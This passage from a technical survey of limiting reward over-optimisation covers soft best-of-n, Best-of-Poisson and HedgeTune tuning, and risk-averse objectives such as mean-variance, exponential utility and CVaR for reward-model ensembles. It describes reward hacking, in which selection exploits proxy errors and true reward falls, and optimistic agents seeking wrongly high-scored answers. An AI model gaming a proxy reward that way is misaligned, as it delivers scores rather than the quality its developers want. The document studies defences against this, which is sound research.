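As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the softmax policy from the previous section. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most $\sinh^2(1/2\tau)/n$. With 100 samples, the bound is 0.014 nats at τ = 0.5, but 55 nats at τ = 0.1, which is too loose to be useful. At low temperatures, the softmax policy may depend on responses too rare to appear among 100 samples.

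The limited sample also provides some protection. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, show that for scores between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n raises no response's probability by more than a factor of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-1/\tau}},$$

and that the logarithm of this factor is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference policy. With n = 100 and τ = 0.5 the factor is 6.9, compared with 100 for best-of-100. A quantiliser's guarantee depends on a ceiling of the same kind, so soft best-of-100 at this temperature multiplies the expected amount of any harm by at most 6.9. Even when scores have no upper limit, the factor cannot exceed n.

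### Does true reward turn only once?

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace each proxy score with its rank u, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score lower. Ranks run from 0 to 1 whatever the reward model's units, which removes the problem of a temperature that changes meaning when the scores are rescaled. It also discards any information in the size of the gaps. Let r(u) be the average true reward of responses at rank u. The best of n responses has a rank with density $nu^{n-1}$, so the mean true reward is

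$$V(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

In the toy example, the true reward r(u) at proxy-score quantile u is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, scaled to a maximum of 1. It is highest at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. Under best-of-n sampling, the mean true reward is 0.19 for a single response, peaks at 0.68 when n is 12 or 13, and falls to 0.32 at n = 80.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point as selection gets stronger. It has three conditions:

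- Stronger selection always raises the odds of a higher-ranked response against a lower-ranked one.
- The proportional change in a response's probability, when selection gets slightly stronger, varies continuously with rank and is always larger at higher ranks.
- True reward is bounded. It must also be non-negative, which adding a constant can ensure.

Best-of-n and the exact softmax policy both satisfy the two conditions on selection, but the guarantee does not extend to soft best-of-n. The theorem leaves four possible patterns, which differ in the slope of r(u) at each end.

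| Pattern as selection gets stronger | Slope of r(u) at the lowest ranks | Slope of r(u) at the highest ranks |
|---|---|---|
| True reward improves throughout | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
| It rises, then falls ("reward hacking") | Positive | Negative |
| It falls, then rises ("reward grokking") | Negative | Positive |
| It declines from the start | Zero or negative | Zero or negative |

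The theorem as stated is too strong. Suppose true reward is 1 for responses between the 40th and 70th percentiles of proxy score and between the 98.5th and 99.9th, and 0 for all others. This example meets all three conditions, but the mean true reward rises from 0.31 at n = 1 to 0.36 at n = 2, falls to 0.16 at n = 9, rises to 0.77 near n = 190 and falls to 0.37 by n = 1,000. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with the strength of selection.

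*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that does hold for best-of-n. The mean true reward V(n) changes direction no more often than r(u), the true reward at proxy rank u. So if true reward rises with proxy rank up to some point and then falls, V(n) has at most one peak. That peak may be at n = 1, in which case a developer sees only the decline.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

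Best-of-n gives only coarse control, because n must be a whole number and going from one response to two is already a large step. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which makes n random. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that there is always at least one response, generates that many and returns the highest-scoring one. The developer can set μ to any positive value. The returned response has a rank with density

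$$(\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)},$$

which is close to the density of a softmax over ranks. When the two have the same expected rank, their KL divergences from the reference policy differ by at most 0.007 nats. At μ = 10, for example, the system generates 11 responses on average and the expected rank is 0.91, as it would be under a softmax with τ of about 0.09. Best-of-Poisson is thus a cheap way to imitate a softmax policy, and it inherits that policy's vulnerability to errors in the ranking.

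HedgeTune is their procedure for finding the turning point. The developer collects responses that have both a proxy score and a true score, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and searches numerically for the setting at which a little more selection neither raises nor lowers true reward. For best-of-n, the condition is

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The factor 1 + n log u is positive only for ranks above $e^{-1/n}$, or roughly the top 1/n of responses. The equation therefore balances the true reward of those responses against the true reward of the rest. In the toy example the solution is n = √156, or about 12.5, which agrees with the peak at 12 or 13.

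For soft best-of-n, the developer fixes n and tunes the temperature τ. Lowering τ moves probability towards higher-ranked responses, which helps only if those responses also tend to have higher true reward. HedgeTune searches for the τ at which the covariance between rank and true reward is zero. This covariance is weighted by the softmax probabilities and averaged over many batches. The researchers report that their standard estimates became numerically unstable in this setting.

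A search of this kind can also stop at the wrong setting if true reward has more than one peak. In the example with two bands of good responses, it might stop at n = 2 and miss a peak more than twice as high near n = 190. A simple way to guard against this, when the data allow it, is to plot true reward over the whole range of settings.

### How much does tuning help?

Khalaf and colleagues first tested temperature tuning on errors they introduced deliberately. A Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and the researchers treated an existing reward model's scores as the true scores. The proxy matched these scores except among the best summaries, where they reversed the order. They measured success as the chance that the selected summary's true score beat a randomly chosen summary's by at least 10%. Even when only the top 5% were reversed,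 soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature did about 10% better than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

Their more realistic experiment used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold scores, and the proxies were much smaller, with 44 million parameters. The researchers trained these proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with noise in either none or 25% of the labels, and repeated each run with four random seeds. As n grew, true reward was more likely to rise and then fall when the proxy had noisy labels or little data. In those cases, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed nearly level at larger n. In some runs true reward declined from the start, so picking a response at random was best, and in a few it fell or stayed flat before rising.

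A developer who stops best-of-n at the right n therefore gets the same reward from fewer samples. Softness is more useful when n is already fixed too high, or when a developer wants to limit the harm from a poor choice of n. Khalaf and colleagues later reported that tuning also reduced over-optimisation on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two benchmarks of difficult exam questions, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

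Gains in robotics look modest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models with two kinds of error in the predicted dynamics. When the predicted dynamics were under-responsive, a temperature of 1/16 raised safe task completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. When they were over-responsive, a temperature of 1/8 raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2%.

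### When softness pays and when it only loses reward

Aminian and colleagues address this question through regret, the amount of true reward that a policy gives up compared with the best possible one. They convert both proxy and true rewards to ranks between 0 and 1, and measure the proxy's error by

$$\varepsilon_\tau = \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{(V-U)^2/\tau}\right].$$

At a very high temperature this is the mean squared error over the reference policy's responses. As τ falls, the largest errors count for more, and at τ = 0 only the largest squared error matters. Let C be 1 divided by the probability that the reference policy writes a response with the highest true reward, and let Ĉ be the same quantity for the highest proxy reward. The regret of soft best-of-n is then at most

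$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\tau}\left(\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C}\right) + \sqrt{2\log\!\left(1+\frac{\hat C-1}{n}\right)} + \tau\log C.$$

The terms are the losses from errors in the proxy, from having only n samples, and from not always taking the top score. For best-of-n, the error measure becomes ε₀, the largest squared error, and the last term disappears.

Softness improves the bound when

$$\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_0}-\sqrt{\varepsilon_\tau}\right)\left(\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C}\right) > \tau\log C.$$

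If the proxy ranks every response correctly, both error measures are zero and softness only adds a loss. Softness also only adds a loss if every response has an error of the same size, because averaging the errors then gives the same result as taking the largest. Softness can improve the bound when a few errors are much larger than the typical one.

That account of the trade-off is sensible, but the inequality compares upper bounds, and the policy with the lower bound may still have the higher regret. The bounds are also very loose. In a numerical example from the paper, rewards are 0 or 1, the reference policy writes a top response 5% of the time, and n is 256. The bound for best-of-n is 9.3, although regret can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the proxy mislabels 5% of responses, the lowest bound for soft best-of-n is 5.2, at τ = 0.53. If it mislabels half of them, the lowest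 bound is 9.3, at τ = 0.24. A developer who minimised the bound would therefore select harder when the proxy is no better than chance, although they should select less hard.

The same paper's experiments are better evidence. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and GPT-4o rated how harmless each selected answer was. Selecting with ArmoRM, a strong reward model, raised harmlessness substantially. With Beaver, a weaker one, best-of-n lowered harmlessness at large n, and softer selection reduced the drop. All the Beaver scores were between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 on a normalised scale, so softer selection limited a small loss but produced little gain.

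### Calibrating the reference model too

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, the Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL) paper that raises reference probabilities to a power α, also includes a method for choosing α and τ together. An optimiser starts from α = β = 1, where β = 1/τ, and repeatedly adjusts both numbers to increase the average true reward on a small labelled set. The developer then freezes them.

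The researchers tested this on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with images, using 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 for evaluation. They paired LLaVA-1.5-7B with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. LLaVA alone answers 63.4% of the questions correctly when sampled normally and 66.1% when it always gives its most likely answer. The calibrated combination generally did better than either model alone. With an accurate reward model, the best α was close to zero, so LLaVA had little effect on the answers. With a mediocre one, α was larger and LLaVA's confidence had more effect.

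The best β was negative when accuracy was below about 40%, which is roughly chance on this test. A reward model that is wrong more often than chance still carries information, and a negative β uses it by favouring low-scoring answers. HedgeTune corresponds to fixing α at 1 and keeping β at zero or above, so it can only ignore such a reward model. However, a negative β is risky because an accuracy near 40% measured on 200 examples has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a developer could easily reverse a reward model that is slightly better than chance.

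The same method can combine several models by applying a softmax to a weighted sum of their scores for each response. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers combined four small language models, scored each response by its average log-probability per token under each model, and calibrated the weights on another 200 examples. On 1,119 held-out problems, this combination tended to beat best-of-n with any single model's score or with an unweighted sum, and it improved more steadily as n rose to 200. When the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini, wrote the candidates, every method improved only slightly on its 81.5% accuracy.

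Always taking the response with the highest weighted score did even better than sampling from the softmax, so most of the benefit on GSM8K seems to have come from a more accurate score. Once calibration had made the score more accurate, sampling slightly reduced accuracy, as it does in the four-response example when A's score is correct.

### The need for true-reward data

The main objection to all of these methods is that tuning requires samples of the true reward, which developers use a proxy to avoid collecting. Khalaf and colleagues reply that calibration is done only once, needs only a small set of paired scores, and works without access to the internals of either model. Fitting one or two numbers should take far less data than training a better reward model. When people can't label enough responses, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using an AI judge or a larger reward model that is too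 expensive to run every time. The calibration is then only as good as that model, and any error it shares with the proxy will go undetected.

The amount of data needed also depends on how strongly the system selects. Best-of-n with a large n draws mostly on the top 1/n of responses, and Gui and colleagues show that errors confined to a small top fraction δ can change the mean true reward by at most about nδ times its range. If the worst errors lie in the top 0.1%, they can lower the mean by at most 1% of the range at n = 10, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000. A few dozen labelled responses per prompt therefore provide almost no information about selection from a thousand. The realistic experiment by Khalaf and colleagues had about 10 million gold scores available, which was practical only because a model supplied them. Calibration needs far less labelling for mathematics problems, where one reference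 answer is enough to check every response.

A setting that works may also stop working when the prompts or models change. Gui and colleagues had a reward model called Tulu score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the reward model's input included the question, accuracy peaked at n = 64. With only the answer as input, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256. When they kept the usual input format but masked the question, accuracy peaked at n = 96 and did not fall significantly afterwards, which suggests that the input format caused much of the early peak and decline. In the robot experiments, too, no single temperature was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error. Aminian and colleagues chose temperatures by grid search, and the non-zero values of 1/τ they plotted ranged from 2 to 128 for Beaver but only from 0.1 to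 1 for another weak reward model.

Developers can recalibrate whenever they change the reward model, the language model or the kind of prompt. They can also check whether they need to limit optimisation at all. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and found that failures among the top-scoring responses were rare and occurred only in code generation. Their procedure splits the labelled prompts in half. If the top four responses in one half are worse on average than a random pick, the developer uses that half to choose a cap on n, the number of responses sampled per prompt, and the other half to test it. The cap performed about as well as a version of soft best-of-n, and the procedure left selection unchanged where the check found no problem.

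Other researchers change the selection rule. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge a method by how often its responses win pairwise comparisons, rather than by average true reward. They prove that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal on this measure under mild conditions but is still vulnerable to reward hacking, and they propose a variant that provably eliminates it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) is based on the idea that the worst errors come from responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and it makes selection pessimistic about them. A temperature can't single out these responses, because it acts only on the score.

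## What does a penalty on variance do?

Unlike a softmax temperature, a risk-averse objective gives a doubtful score a lower value than a reliable score of the same size, usually by subtracting a penalty that grows with variance. But variance can come from quite different places. In each of these cases the values 0 and 12 count equally, so the mean is 6 and the variance is 36:

- A coin toss pays 0 or 12. Everyone knows what heads and tails are worth, and the variance comes from chance.
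- Half the reward models in an ensemble score an answer at 0 and half at 12. The answer has a single true reward, and the variance reflects uncertainty about what it is.
- An answer scores 12 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. Nothing here need be random or unknown, and the variance reflects disagreement between objectives.

More data can resolve uncertainty about what an answer is worth, but it can't make a fair coin predictable or determine how much helpfulness should count against harmlessness. Uncertainty about the reward matters most for over-optimisation, because an exploit that earns the same high proxy score every time has no variance, and an agent that penalises only randomness in outcomes will still choose it. *Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization* (Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues, 2022) separates inherent randomness from imperfect knowledge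 in a similar way, and applies its risk measures to the randomness.

Researchers sometimes penalise one kind of variance in order to reduce another. In *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) aim to make outcomes less variable, but their penalty measures how much the agent's estimates of an action's value fluctuate or disagree during learning. These estimates can stabilise while outcomes remain just as random. The penalty still worked well in their tests, and in a case study of superconductor manufacturing it cut the standard deviation of total reward per episode by 63%.

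### The mean-variance objective and its flaw

The mean-variance objective, which Harry Markowitz brought into finance in 1952, values an uncertain reward R at

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{a}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(R),$$

where a is the risk-aversion coefficient. It belongs to a family of objectives that subtract a power of the standard deviation σ:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - c\,\sigma^{p}.$$

Setting p = 2 and c = a/2 gives the mean-variance objective.

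The power p determines how the penalty changes when rewards are rescaled. With p = 1, the penalty has the same units as the reward, so multiplying every reward by 10 changes no choices. With p = 2, the same change makes the penalty 100 times as large but the mean only 10 times, so the developer must divide c by 10 to get the same behaviour. The variances of independent gambles add, so with p = 2 the penalty on a hundred identical independent gambles is a hundred times the penalty on one. With p = 1 it is only ten times as large, which makes the agent more willing to accept a gamble as part of a long series than on its own.

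Suppose the penalty equals the variance, and the agent must choose between a certain reward of 0 and a coin toss that gives 0 or 10. The toss has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so its penalised value is 5 − 25 = −20. The agent therefore takes the certain 0, even though the toss never gives less and gives more half the time. In an ensemble, the same rule ranks an answer that half the models score at 0 and half at 10 below an answer that every model scores at 0.

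The flaw arises because variance counts good surprises as well as bad ones. Raise one possible outcome x, which has probability q, by a small amount δ. The mean μ rises by qδ and the variance by about 2q(x − μ)δ, so at p = 2 the value changes by

$$q\,\delta\,\bigl[1 - 2c\,(x-\mu)\bigr].$$

This is negative whenever x is more than 1/(2c) above the mean. In the example, that means any x above 5.5, so raising the prize of 10 lowers the toss's score.

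Penalising any other power p of the standard deviation has the same problem. A coin toss with no possible loss is worth less than nothing if the prize is large enough when p is above 1, or small enough when p is below 1. At p = 1, the agent turns down any free lottery ticket whose chance of winning is below c²/(1 + c²), whatever the prize. Even with a mild penalty of c = 0.1, it refuses a free ticket with a 0.5% chance of winning.

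Economists have known about this flaw for a long time, and Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2025), in *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences*, study the smallest change that removes it. Their objective lets the agent throw away part of a reward before calculating the mean and variance, which amounts to capping the reward at a level that depends on the gamble. In the coin toss, the best cap is 1, so a win of 10 counts as 1 and the toss has a value of 0.25, just above the sure 0. However, the agent then values a toss for 0 or 1 and a toss for 0 or 10 equally.

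### Variance over many steps

A mean-variance objective can also make an agent turn down reward when the penalty applies to its total reward over a series of decisions. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a two-step example. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and at the second step the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a sure 1. Always choosing the 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing it only when the first step gave 0 makes the total exactly 1. If the penalty is more than 2 times the variance, the second plan has the higher value, so the agent chooses 0 at the second step after receiving 1 at the first.

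That plan is also unstable, because the first reward is fixed once it arrives, and an agent that then compared its options afresh would take the second 1. An objective is time-inconsistent when, as here, the best plan at the start differs from the plan the agent would choose partway through. Time inconsistency rules out the standard way of solving such problems, dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and finds the best choice in each situation regardless of how the agent got there.

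Mannor and Tsitsiklis also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given mean within a given variance, so no algorithm is likely to solve every case efficiently. In their proof, the process stops at 0 half the time. Otherwise, the agent must add or subtract a fixed whole number at each of a series of steps. The variance is zero only if the additions and subtractions cancel exactly, so the agent has to split the numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known hard problem. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes the general problem as having no efficient method.

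One workaround, from Bisi and colleagues, is to include the running total in what the agent observes and fix a guess at the mean. The task then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a quadratic function of the total as its reward. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating the guess, but it may reach only a local optimum.

These difficulties concern variance in the total over many steps. If a developer subtracts an ensemble's variance from the score of a complete answer, the result is another score for that answer, which ordinary training can maximise, although the rule still favours a sure 0.

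### Exponential utility

An agent with exponential utility maximises the expected value of

$$u(R) = \frac{1-e^{-aR}}{a}.$$

Each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the last, but always adds some. To find the certainty equivalent C, set u(C) equal to the expected utility of the gamble. This gives $e^{-aC} = \mathbb{E}[e^{-aR}]$, and therefore

$$C = -\frac{1}{a}\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-aR}\bigr].$$

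Expanding the logarithm in powers of a gives

$$C = \mu - \frac{a}{2}\sigma^2 + \frac{a^2}{6}\kappa_3 - \dots,$$

where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, positive when the most extreme outcomes are high and negative when they are low. The mean-variance objective is the first two terms. If R has a normal distribution, the later terms are all zero and the two objectives agree exactly. For other distributions they agree only when a times the spread is small, as the toss for 0 or 10 illustrates.

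| Risk aversion (a) | Certainty equivalent under exponential utility | Mean minus a/2 times variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 0.69 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.35 | −20 |

The exact value approaches 0 but never falls below it. Because u always increases, improving any possible outcome raises the certainty equivalent; it lies between the worst outcome and the mean. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) lists these properties and calls the formula by its usual name, the entropic risk measure. It also covers negative values of a, which make the agent risk-seeking and put the certainty equivalent above the mean.

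Exponential utility is also much easier to use over many steps. A reward that the agent has already received multiplies $e^{-aR}$ by the same factor for every option, so it can't affect later choices. In the two-step example, the agent takes the second 1 whether or not it won the first. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, for problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, dynamic programming can exactly optimise only the exponential certainty equivalent and its limit at a = 0, the plain mean. This is true even if the algorithm tracks the whole distribution of rewards.

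Bahrami and colleagues discount later rewards by a factor γ per step and apply the certainty equivalent at every step. The value of a state is then the highest available sum of the immediate reward and γ times the certainty equivalent of the next state's value. This keeps dynamic programming possible but can require a lot of data, because a very cautious agent gives great weight to bad outcomes that may be too rare to appear in its data. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent learning from a fixed dataset needs a number of samples that grows like $e^{|a|/(1-\gamma)}$, where 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. At a = 1, going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies this factor by about 22,000.

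### An adversary who pays for changes

The same formula describes a worst case. Suppose an adversary can replace the agent's beliefs p about the reward with any other distribution Q, but must pay 1/a for each nat of KL divergence. Then

$$-\frac{1}{a}\log\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-aR}\bigr] = \min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R] + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\}.$$

The proof is the earlier derivation of the softmax with the signs reversed. The adversary minimises expected reward plus a KL penalty, so it chooses a softmax that favours low rewards:

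$$Q^*(r) \propto p(r)\,e^{-ar}.$$

In the coin toss at a = 1, the adversary moves almost all the probability onto the outcome of 0. The penalty for going from one half to certainty is log 2 nats, or 0.69, so the toss is worth 0.69. A larger a reduces the penalty, and the value falls towards the worst possible outcome. The variance formula can fall below that outcome. It values the toss at −20, which is not the expected value under any belief about a coin that yields 0 or 10.

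This interpretation makes exponential utility a natural choice when the reward is uncertain. A developer who trains an ensemble has a rough distribution over what an answer is worth, and wants a value that allows for the distribution being somewhat wrong. But the adversary can only change the probabilities of rewards that p already considers possible. If every model in the ensemble gives a bad answer the same high score, the adversary can't lower that score at any value of a.

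### Power-law utility and conditional value at risk

Power-law utility makes caution depend on how large the reward already is. For positive rewards,

$$u(R) = \frac{R^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho},$$

with log R in place of this expression when ρ = 1. A larger ρ means more risk aversion, and the square-root utility in the opening examples has ρ = 1/2. Near a reward of R, the agent behaves as if its risk-aversion coefficient were ρ/R, so for small gambles

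$$C \approx \mu - \frac{\rho}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

At ρ = 2, the certainty equivalent is the harmonic mean of the possible rewards. It is 9.9 for a coin toss between 9 and 11, and 99.99 for one between 99 and 101, so the same spread reduces the value below the mean by a tenth as much when the mean is ten times higher. An agent with exponential utility and a = 0.2 would subtract about 0.1 in both cases.

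Multiplying all rewards by a constant therefore leaves a power-law agent's choices unchanged, while adding a constant can alter them. Exponential utility has the opposite properties. It suits reward models better because their scores have no natural zero, although the developer must adjust the coefficient a whenever the spread of the scores changes. Under a power law with ρ of 1 or more, any chance of a zero reward also reduces the certainty equivalent to zero, however good the other possible outcomes are.

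Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AIs to be cautious about money and computing power, also favours exponential over power-law utility. A power-law agent would take bigger gambles as it grew richer, and trainers would need to know how rich it believed it was in order to reward the right behaviour. Exponential utility also has an upper limit, so with a = 0.01 per dollar, an AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of any sum, however large. The proposal concerns resources under an AI's control, but the same calculation applies to a reward model that occasionally produces absurdly high scores.

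Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst outcomes. At level α, the agent looks only at the worst fraction α of the distribution. At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the minimum. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, also write it as a worst case, in which an adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α:

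$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{Q\,\le\, p/\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[R].$$

CVaR applies the quantiliser's limit to bad outcomes, with α in place of q. Exponential utility is related to CVaR as a softmax is to a quantiliser. Like q, α doesn't depend on the units of reward or change when a constant is added to every reward.

CVaR never ranks a gamble below an option that can't do better, but it may score the two equally. At α = 0.5, the toss for 0 or 10 is worth 0, the same as a sure 0, because CVaR averages only the worst half of outcomes.

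Over many steps, CVaR has the same problems as mean-variance objectives. In an example adapted from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), an agent incurs a cost of 0 or 2, with equal probability, at each of two steps. The average total cost over the worst half of runs is 3. Taking the worst half at each step separately gives a total of 4, because it assumes the higher cost both times. Applying CVaR at each step is time-consistent but more pessimistic than applying it to whole runs, which is not time-consistent.

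A popular shortcut for whole runs was to track a changing risk level and apply dynamic programming to it. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this method can return the wrong policy however finely it divides the risk levels. Godbout and Durand then constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level, and they advise training a separate policy for the desired level. To compute CVaR over an ensemble's scores for a complete answer, a developer only needs to sort the scores and average the lowest ones.

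### One formula for reward-model ensembles

Developers with an ensemble of reward models commonly use one of three rules to combine the scores: take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from the exponential certainty equivalent. For K models with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, it is

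$$C = -\frac{1}{a}\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-a r_i}\right).$$

As a approaches 0, the adversary's changes are too heavily penalised and C becomes the mean. As a grows without limit, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and C becomes the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, C is exactly the mean minus a/2 times the variance. Choosing between the rules therefore requires assumptions about how far to distrust the ensemble and how its scores are distributed.

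An ensemble's scores need not be close to normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten models, of which eight give a suspect answer a high score and two give it a low one. If the high scores are 2 and the low scores are −2, the mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| Risk aversion (a) | Exact value | Mean minus a/2 times variance |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
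| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 4 | −1.60 | −3.92 |
| Without limit | −2.00 | Falls without limit |

At a = 1 the variance formula gives a value that is too high, because it doesn't account for the extreme scores all being low. At a = 4 it gives −3.92, which is far too low. All ten models gave scores above that, so no weighted average of their scores could equal it. Hahami and colleagues divide by nine rather than ten when they estimate the variance, which would change the last two finite values to −0.22 and −4.49.

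One suggested correction to the variance formula for lopsided distributions is to add the next terms of the expansion. That works here at a = 0.25, where the third term brings the approximation from 0.88 to 0.82. At a = 1 it makes the approximation worse, moving it from −0.08 to −1.10, because the series stops converging when a is above about 0.86. The exact formula takes only ten exponentials and a logarithm, so there is little reason to approximate it.

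Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance formula as the default. They argue that ensembles usually have only three to ten members, too few to estimate anything beyond the variance, and that even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models. They also point out that the exact formula tends to be too high in small samples and, when a is large, depends heavily on a single low score. The exact formula does have these weaknesses, but unlike the variance formula, it always stays within the range of the scores. Neither formula can reflect a flaw that every model in the ensemble misses. If each new model had a 20% chance of giving the flawed answer a low score, an ensemble of five would have no low scores about a third of the time, and both formulas would then return 2.

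The variance formula is better justified when the uncertainty comes from a model that assumes a normal distribution. Some reward models replace the ensemble with a Bayesian final layer, which produces a mean and a variance for each answer. The formula is then exact, and a very low value is no longer absurd, since a normal distribution has no lowest possible reward. But if low rewards are heavy-tailed, the average of $e^{-aR}$ can be infinite, and Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR instead.

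### The optimistic version

A different starting point leads to the same formula with the opposite sign. Hahami and colleagues treat $e^{r/\tau}$ as the probability that an answer with reward r is "optimal", after shifting rewards so that the highest is 0. They average this probability over their uncertainty about r and apply Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior. The answer's effective reward is then

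$$\tau\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{r/\tau}\bigr],$$

which is never below the mean. For a normal distribution it is the mean plus the variance divided by 2τ, so uncertainty makes an answer more attractive.

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set a = 1/τ in the pessimistic version, so that the adversary's penalty has the same coefficient as the KL penalty on the policy. Each reward model on its own would multiply an answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, before normalisation. The optimistic rule then uses the arithmetic mean of these factors across the ensemble, averaging the scores uses their geometric mean, and the pessimistic rule uses their harmonic mean. If the disputed answer above and an answer that all ten models score at 1 have the same reference probability, and τ = 1, the optimistic rule makes the disputed answer 2.2 times as likely as the undisputed one, and averaging the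 scores makes it 1.2 times as likely. The pessimistic rule makes the undisputed answer 4.3 times as likely as the disputed one.

Hahami and colleagues describe a = 1/τ as a principled default that avoids tuning a separate coefficient, but they acknowledge that the two settings serve different purposes and need not be equal. When they are tied, raising the temperature to soften the policy also lowers a, which makes the agent less cautious about disputed scores.

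Optimism can be useful when the rewards are reliable. *CurveRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, places several standard training methods on a scale of risk preference that uses the same exponential formula. Moving towards risk-seeking gives exponentially more weight to high-reward responses. In that setting, rewards vary between a model's attempts at a problem, and a rare success is worth learning from if a checker can verify the solution. Optimism can be harmful when the rewards vary between reward models judging one answer. Suppose nine models score an answer at 0 and the tenth scores it at 10. With a and τ both equal to 1, the pessimistic rule values the answer at 0.1 and the optimistic rule at 7.7, so an optimistic agent would seek out answers that a single model wrongly scores highly.

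## Does penalising uncertain reward estimates reduce over-optimisation?

Lowering the reward where it is uncertain can help a great deal if the uncertainty estimates are right. In an example from *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), an agent starts by choosing among three options with equal probability, then optimises noisy estimates of their rewards. If it ignores how noisy each estimate is, it has a 39% chance of doing worse than at the start. Taking the variances into account cuts that chance to 0.15%. Developers of language models have to estimate the variances as well as the rewards, and the variance estimates are useful only if they are high where the reward estimates are wrong.

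### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment, adding ensembles of reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. In the main tests, each ensemble had five 44-million-parameter proxies trained on the same data. The proxies differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Human raters often disagree about a quarter of the time, so the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped. They compared single reward models with ensembles that used the mean, minimum and variance-penalty rules.

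Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules for combining the five models (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) beat the average single model's final gold score, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still over-optimised, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. Much of the benefit therefore came from combining five models, and the two more cautious rules helped mainly when the labels were noisy.

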